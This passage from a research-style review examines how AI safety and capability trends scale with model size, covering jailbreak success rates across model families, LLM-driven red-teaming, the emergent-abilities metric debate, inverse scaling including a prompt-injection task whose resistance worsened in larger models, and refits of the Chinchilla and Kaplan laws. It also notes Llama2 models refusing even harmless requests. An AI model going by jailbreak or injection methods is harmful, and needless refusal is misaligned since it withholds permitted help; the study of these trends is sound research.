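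Family intercepts can't correct for something else that changes with size inside a family, as distillation does in Gemma-2. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested 12 models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12.6% at 72 billion in Qwen2.5, and from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion in Llama. But Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters locally in a compressed form and used online services for the larger ones. Either difference could account for part of the decline. Pal acknowledges this and notes that the decisive control would be to run one model both ways.

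### Studies with more models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered many model sizes but only two families, with ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and five of Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion. Most of their tests involved classifiers without safety training, which they attacked by adding an automatically optimised string to the input. For Pythia models that judged film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to less than 20% for the largest. For Pythia models that detected spam, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam. In a separate test of harmful requests on chat versions of Qwen2.5, robustness rose steadily with size.

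Ten model sizes can show the shape of a trend within a family, including reversals that three sizes would miss. *JailBound* (2026) found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was easier to jailbreak than both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models it tested. Pal's study tested Qwen2.5 at only 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, so it could not have found a peak at 14 billion.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used language models to jailbreak 29 targets, which included models from five open families (Llama2, Llama3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and closed models such as Gemini and Claude. They compared models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rather than by size. The most successful attack on each target was less effective for targets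 with higher scores, with an R² of 0.83.

That R² leaves out four of the 29 targets: the three Llama2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 model. All four were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues disclose the exclusion beside the result. They suggest that the Llama2 models were harder to jailbreak because they tend to refuse even harmless requests, and that the Llama3 model may have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the trend. The exclusion is still post hoc, and the four models show that a developer's safety training can outweigh the effect of general capability.

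Among the remaining families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna followed similar curves, but attackers needed a larger capability advantage to succeed against Llama3. The Qwen2.5 curve predicted the results for the closed reasoning models well. Panfilov and colleagues could not tell whether future models would have safeguards more like Llama3's or Qwen2.5's, so they based their forecast on the median trend across targets, again without the four outliers.

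The 22 attackers and 29 targets form more than 600 pairs, but they provide far fewer than 600 independent observations because each model appears in many pairs. The five model families aren't entirely separate either, because Vicuna models are fine-tuned Llama models. Still, Vicuna was much easier to jailbreak than Llama2, so related models don't necessarily have similar results on every measure.

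## Choice of metric and the dispute over emergent abilities

The shape of a trend depends partly on how the researcher scores each model, so adding models and families does not settle it. The same answers may seem to show steady improvement with model size under one scoring rule and a sudden jump from no ability to strong ability at a certain size under another. A dangerous capability that appears suddenly would leave developers less time to prepare than one that grows steadily.

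### How scoring changes the curve

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, such as a long number, and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact match, a common metric, gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If token errors are independent, the model gets credit with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
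| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The largest step in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.80, raises exact match by only 0.11, while the much smaller step from 0.90 to 0.98 raises it by 0.47. A plot of exact match therefore starts almost flat and then climbs steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls at every step. A small test makes the start look even flatter, because on 100 questions the model in the first row would score exactly zero about 91% of the time.

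Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. If a model's probability for the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The score on the whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

### The claim of 2022 and its re-analysis

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from models that are now obsolete. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the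 largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appeared also differed between model families. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because it had better training data. Wei and colleagues therefore did not claim that any ability requires a specific size.

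Wei and colleagues also saw the problem with exact match. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, the models' loss on the correct answer (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave it) fell even at sizes where their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought exact match didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right.

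Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the metric the main explanation. In their illustration, the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero.

The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), and the probability of getting L tokens right is exp(−L·loss). So the negative logarithm of exact-match accuracy is L·(N/c)^α, a power law with the same exponent as the loss. In this idealised case, the jump is fully predictable from small models, as long as the researcher can measure their very low success rates.

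Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer, performance improved steadily. Four points are weak evidence that a curve is smooth. Generating more test questions gave a stronger result. Every model then scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

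They next looked at which BIG-Bench metrics had produced the reported jumps. To find candidates, they used an emergence score, which divides the full range of a model family's results by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps).

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50 give a score of 49, while a steady climb from 1 to 50 over the same five sizes gives 4. At most five of 39 metrics had high scores. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share partly reflects how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the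 Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in measured ability in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, its average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the network seemed, for some cut-offs, to suddenly become able to reconstruct pictures. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when they received credit only for getting a whole series right.

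The re-analysis also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, BIG-Bench has some 88,000 curves (the paper wrongly puts the number at about a million), and some will jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of the reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, but they did not conclude that language models cannot have such abilities.

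### Jumps that survive a continuous score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, the average prediction error on the training text, rather than by size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 data sets. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight data sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

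For the two exam data sets, Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from scoring answers as right or wrong. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but this was misleading. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that puts 0.7 on an option picked at random and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, it scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right option. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve such as LaMDA's is therefore evidence of growing ability only where it beats the score for spreading probability evenly.

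However, the threshold is hard to use for forecasting. Pretraining loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so the value of 2.2 does not apply to another developer's models. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for an ability that no model has yet shown.

### When pass or fail is what matters

A continuous metric can be easier to forecast but fail to measure the outcome that matters. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares an emergent ability to clearing a hurdle. An athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and in a race only clearing the hurdle matters. Many dangerous tasks are similar. For example, a program for breaking into a computer system either works or doesn't.

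*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that researchers may identify the smooth metric only in hindsight, after the natural one has jumped. It also expresses doubt that researchers can predict the metric people care about from the smooth one. In the ten-token example, the formula p^10 assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. With an accuracy of 0.90 per token, exact match could be 0, if every answer contains exactly one mistake, or 0.90, if all the mistakes fall in a tenth of the answers. A researcher who forecasts accuracy per token perfectly could therefore still be badly wrong about how often the whole answer is right. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, made the related objection in Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the re-analysis does not explain how to predict which metrics will jump.

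Which metric suits a safety forecast depends on who would misuse the model and how. An expert who can repair a nearly correct answer benefits from every mistake the model avoids, so the number of mistakes is informative. A novice may need an answer that works without changes. Someone who can check answers automatically can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the model with an exact match of 0.11 would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 68% of the time, so a test that allows one attempt would greatly understate how dangerous the model is when used this way.

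### Averages that hide two groups of runs

Most scaling studies include only one training run at each model size. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their seeds. At some sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not.

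If a share q of the runs succeed, the average score is

average = q·s + (1 − q)·f,

where s and f are the average scores of successful and failed runs. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as models grow, the average rises from 30.5% to 64.5%, a range in which no single model scores. A researcher with one run per size would see either 5% or 90% each time, and the size at which her curve jumps would be partly luck.

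In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually. On a counting task with 250 seeds, they could pick one seed whose scores rose steadily with model size and another whose scores jumped.

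The split between groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so exact match did not cause it. There was also a real threshold in model size. The smallest models all failed, and successful runs first appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the size the task requires.

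Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so to test real language models, Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset their final layers and trained them further, with 80 seeds for each mixture of training data. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and others 25% or more, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Loss on the answers also fell into separate groups (p < 0.001). The copies near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so the split provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning, but it does show how a formatting failure can look like a missing ability.

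Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in ordinary pretraining. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low during training and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. The models' attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens they drew on, changed at the same time. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the checkpoint before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is direct evidence of a sudden internal change, although in small models and on tasks consisting of a single prompt.

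Runs also differ because developers choose different training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations they tried came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who does equally little tuning at every size will therefore tend to understate how well the small models can perform, which steepens the trend. In a family with one published run per size, a model far from the line, like the 16-billion Alder model, may be there because of its seed or its settings.

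By late 2026 researchers broadly agreed that the choice of metric partly explains emergent abilities, but not on how much it explains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metric choice accounts for some reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. One of its examples is that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast fitted to results without that prompt would have missed the jump, whichever metric it used.

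### How often tasks follow a predictable trend

Sudden jumps are only one way for a trend to fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several bodies of text. "Downstream" tasks are those a model performs after pretraining, such as answering questions. In the best case, performance y follows the model's prediction error on held-out text, x, according to

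y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

which becomes a straight line once the researcher plots y against exp(c·x). Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to such a line for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks on which performance fell, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or suddenly took off.

Lourie and colleagues classified the tasks by the shapes of their curves and state no numerical cut-off for a close fit. Other readers might classify borderline tasks differently, and moving five tasks into or out of the predictable group would change the share from 39% to 50% or 28%. The researchers also grouped tasks with S-shaped curves with those that suddenly took off, because they considered such curves hard to extrapolate, and the share depends on that choice too. The 39% figure therefore applies to these tasks under this classification and is not a general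 success rate for scaling trends.

Their comparison of two studies depends less on such judgements. Ten of the tasks also appeared in work by Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained their own models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two studies had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of prediction error. Gadre's models covered a wider range and showed a trend. Lourie and colleagues had good reason to exclude another task, SIQA, because the testing software had contained wrong answer labels.

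The measure on the horizontal axis can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama seemed to be the better training text when they plotted CoQA scores against prediction error on C4, but C4 seemed better when they plotted the same models' scores against prediction error on computer code.

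*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes the variety of these curves as a major obstacle to forecasting task performance. Lourie and colleagues do not rule out that better methods could make these forecasts more reliable, and they recommend checking that a trend holds for the specific task and set-up before relying on it.

### Declines that turned upward

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It attracted 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest of three classes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models more often kept the usual meaning. McKenzie and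 colleagues attribute these failures to memorised text overriding the instructions. They attribute failures on other tasks to flawed reasoning in the training data, an easier task that resembles the real one, or misleading examples in the prompt.

The contest had a good safeguard against chance findings. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Most of the winning trends held in most model families. But the private models were not trained with much more compute than GPT-3, so the tests could not show that a decline would continue at larger scales, only that it occurred in several developers' models.

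*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again in sufficiently large ones. These results came from PaLM, whose largest version used about 2.5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations in training, whereas the contest's models used at most on the order of 10^23. Extrapolating from the contest's models would have predicted the wrong direction for those tasks. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made all the declines U-shaped or flat.

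On the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer training runs succeeded, while the successful runs did not get worse. A U-shaped average therefore need not mean that individual models get worse and then recover. Finding out whether something similar happened in the contest would require several training runs per model size.

Trends can also reverse in the more dangerous direction. One winning task tested prompt injection by telling the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, and then including one there. Models became better at ignoring this instruction up to a certain size, then became worse. McKenzie and colleagues scored the task by the loss on the correct answer, so the reversal occurred on a continuous metric. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to be safer.

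## What re-analyses of language-model scaling laws found

Researchers who rechecked the best-known scaling laws for training loss, a model's average prediction error on text, found serious errors in the fitting, although the main practical advice still held. These errors occurred even though loss avoids most of the problems that make task scores hard to extrapolate. Loss is continuous and has no pass mark, and developers average it over millions of tokens. Scaling laws for loss also use far more data than safety trends do, often hundreds of training runs by one team using one recipe.

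### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training.

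Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the effects of these two changes cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best D grows in proportion to C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

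Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways.

| Method | What they did | Estimate of a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | found the model size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Parabolas | trained several sizes at each of nine budgets and fitted a parabola to find the best size | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Direct fit | fitted all five coefficients of the law at once | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

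They then tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on nearly every other test. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but one pair of models can't show whether a is 0.46 or 0.50.

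### An optimiser that stopped early

The interval for the direct fit is suspiciously narrow, and the estimate of 0.46 lies outside it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They had no table of the results, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a figure in the original paper. The figure showed each run as a coloured dot, whose position gave the model's size and compute and whose colour gave its loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the loss to about 0.01.

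Using the same equation and the same Huber loss, they estimated a at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. That implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the one Hoffmann and colleagues published. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered data from the original paper by a more precise method and estimated a at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide.

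After the replication appeared, one of the original paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The optimiser, the program that searches for the best coefficients, improves them step by step and stops when further steps make almost no difference. Averaging doesn't change which coefficients are best, but it made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too soon.

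The same fault produced the narrow interval. To estimate the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to 100 random subsets of the data. Each refit also stopped near its starting point, so the coefficients hardly varied.

Rounding made the published law even less accurate. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. Because the law raises D, the number of training tokens, to this power, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, this adds about 0.04 to a predicted loss of 2.4.

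Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the faulty fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while their refit implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The optimal ratio changes with the compute budget and is very sensitive to the exponents. At Gopher's budget, rounding the coefficients raises it from 59 to 93.

Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the direct fit gave smaller optimal model sizes than their other methods did. They attributed this to slight curvature in the data and to the Huber loss, which gave less weight to runs with small budgets. This was plausible, but most of the disagreement disappeared once the optimiser ran to completion.

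### The replicators' own outliers

Besiroglu and colleagues left five outlier runs out of their main fit because the law fitted them badly and they did not know why the losses were so high. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and the fewest tokens per parameter, less than 0.4 in each case. An appendix gives the results with all 245 runs. Standard errors are in brackets.

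| Quantity | Without the five outliers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| a, as reported | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |
| Tokens per parameter, as reported | about 20 | 25.6 |

Excluding the five runs was a post hoc choice, but it is fairly easy to defend. A rule based on tokens per parameter depends on what the researchers chose before training, not on the loss, and developers of real models use far more than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The replicators' main conclusion, that their coefficients fit the data much better than the unrounded originals, also holds with or without the five runs, with a p-value below 10^−15 in both cases.

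The appendix gives weaker support for the recommended ratio. The reported a of 0.512 doesn't follow from the α and β in the same column, since 0.452/(0.345 + 0.452) is 0.567. At Gopher's budget, the coefficients in that column imply about 6 tokens per parameter, not 25.6. Either at least one of the printed figures is wrong or they don't all come from the same fit. Even if the figures were consistent, the 245 runs couldn't determine the ratio precisely, because the standard error for B is five times as large as B itself. The evidence for about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the fit without the outliers, the two other methods and Chinchilla itself.

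### Which errors in model size matter

The recorded model sizes were also uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models from the layer counts and other dimensions in the original paper. With a standard formula, all 50 sizes differed from the reported ones, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. When they refitted the law with these sizes, no coefficient changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

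The law still held because the errors were roughly proportional to model size. If every parameter count N is wrong by the same factor c, the fit multiplies A by c^α and the exponent α stays the same. Adding a fixed number to every count distorts the fit more, because it changes the counts of small models by a much larger percentage than those of big ones. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and when Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million from every count, the estimate of α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

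### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

An error of this kind explains much of the best-known dispute about scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers then built very large models and trained them on comparatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the estimate was too high partly because Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training.

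Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a more important cause was Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of its calculations of model size and compute. Embeddings make up a small share of a large model's parameters but about half of the total in a 20-million-parameter model. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla law, recalculated size and compute without embeddings, and simulated models in Kaplan's range, from under a thousand to 1.6 billion parameters. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.78 with those from the replication.

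They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an a of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out. When embeddings are left out of the count, the true relation is curved even on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated the dispute experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting with a set-up close to Kaplan's and correcting it in stages. The results on one of their two web-text datasets were as follows.

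| Set-up | Estimate of a | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Compute for the model's last layer included | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Training settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.997 |

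The last layer turns the model's internal activations into predictions. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate gradually rises. In Kaplan's set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than many small models should have trained in total. These models needed extra tokens to get past it, so at small budgets the best model seemed smaller than it was, which steepened the trend.

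The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent a only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final set-up reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate. The other changes might have had larger or smaller effects if Porian and colleagues had made them in a different order.

The two reconciliations also address different estimates. Kaplan's team first obtained 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed per step. Pearce and Song tried to explain the 0.73, and the parameter count was nearly enough to do so. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected set-up and had to account for the warm-up and tuning as well.

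Nothing in the fit would have revealed the problem. In the first row of the table, R² is 0.999 and the confidence interval is narrow, yet the exponent is far from the 0.5 that the corrected experiment supports. The mistakes affected small models more than large ones, and the effect varied smoothly with model size, so they changed the slope of the line without scattering the points.

Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that tuning can even determine whether a scaling law is visible. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of larger ones. When they tried only four combinations of training settings per scale, no law appeared. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They also tried six ways of counting parameters and found little difference in how well the laws described and predicted loss. This doesn't necessarily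 contradict Pearce and Song, who studied how to divide a budget between model size and data, because a count that barely affects predictions of loss could still change that division.

### Refitting other laws

Most scaling-law papers don't give enough detail for others to check their fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li et al.) surveyed 51 papers. Of these, 45 reported a quantified law, but 23 did not describe how they fitted it. Fifteen did not define the variables in their equations. Only 19 shared analysis code, and only 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Most papers also reported no meaningful test of the law, such as predicting the loss of a larger model.

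Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws themselves, using the recovered Chinchilla data, runs from Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they varied affected the result. The fitted optimum at large budgets fell below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and rose above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A researcher who trains models on only one side of the true optimum may therefore conclude that the optimum lies on that side. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommended ratio considerably.

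The optimiser's starting point also affected the result. When Li and colleagues started it from Hoffmann's published coefficients, it returned almost the same coefficients, but a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit to the same data. A replication that starts from a published answer can therefore appear to confirm that answer just because the optimiser stayed near it.

Later papers report similar failures. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the optimiser left two coefficients almost exactly at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's equation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that the standard procedure left a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum on four published data sets, and that fits with nearly equal error can give very different forecasts. *On the origin of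 neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that even for Chinchilla's data, the coefficients depend on the range of runs in the fit, and that the usual resampling does not capture this uncertainty.

### A bias without noise

The parabola method has a different weakness, which more data would not fix. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied it to noiseless artificial data that followed the Chinchilla law exactly and still got the wrong answer. At a fixed budget, the curve of loss against the logarithm of size is not a true parabola. Unless α and β are equal, it rises faster on one side, which shifts the lowest point of the fitted parabola away from the real optimum.

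With Chinchilla's exponents and models from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the method recommended 5% too few tokens at a budget of 10^24 operations. With α three times β, it recommended 23% too few. In these tests a was still correct, because the recommendation was off by the same factor at every budget. But researchers don't know the best size in advance, so the sizes they train may not be centred on it. If the sizes are further off-centre at larger budgets, a is wrong as well.

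Czech and colleagues then read the data for Meta's Llama 3 off a published figure. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's published exponent of 0.537 for the growth of training data, which suggests they recovered the data accurately. For the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola fit gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit did. They estimated the resulting waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

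That estimate treats the direct fit as correct. The cause of the gap is also only partly clear, because in a simulation of Llama 3 with badly centred samples, the waste was just 0.2%. When Czech and colleagues removed budgets where the samples were off-centre or the curve was nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed. This supports their diagnosis but doesn't independently test it, because they had designed the filters to remove known weaknesses of the parabola method.

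### What carries over to safety trends

In safety research too, errors distort scaling trends most when they affect small models differently from large ones. Porian and colleagues found such errors in training, but testing can also introduce them. If small models often fail to answer in the required format, as Llama 3.2 1B did in Manek's study, an ability will seem to grow faster with size than it does. Safety researchers who include models with well under a billion parameters should also state whether they count embeddings toward model size, and check whether the slope depends on that choice.

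Safety researchers can publish their data more easily than Hoffmann and colleagues could, because a table of ten or twenty models takes up little space. When a paper gives only a plot, as with Chaudhary and colleagues' evaluation-awareness trend, other researchers may still be able to recover the scores if the file stores each point as a separate shape, as the Chinchilla figure did.

Problems with optimisers matter less for most safety trends. A least-squares line has an exact solution, so there is no search that could stop early. A search can still stop early when researchers add a floor or a ceiling to a power law, or fit several exponents at once.

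Small safety studies also lack the precision of the Chinchilla data. With only ten runs of the same quality, instead of the 240 that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the standard error of a would have been roughly 0.09 and the 95% interval about 0.34 to 0.69. Safety studies of that size usually have noisier scores and models from several developers, whose differences add uncertainty that this calculation leaves out.

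Safety researchers also can't assume that errors will affect their conclusions as little as they affected the Chinchilla advice. Loss changes little near the best model size, so an error of 60% in the number of tokens wasted only 6.5% of the compute. A forecast of when a model will cross a danger threshold doesn't have this tolerance for error. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, the line through all seven models reaches a 10% rate of helping with harmful requests at about 184 billion parameters. Excluding the 16-billion-parameter Alder model lowers that to about 110 billion.

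## Curves that fit equally well and forecast differently

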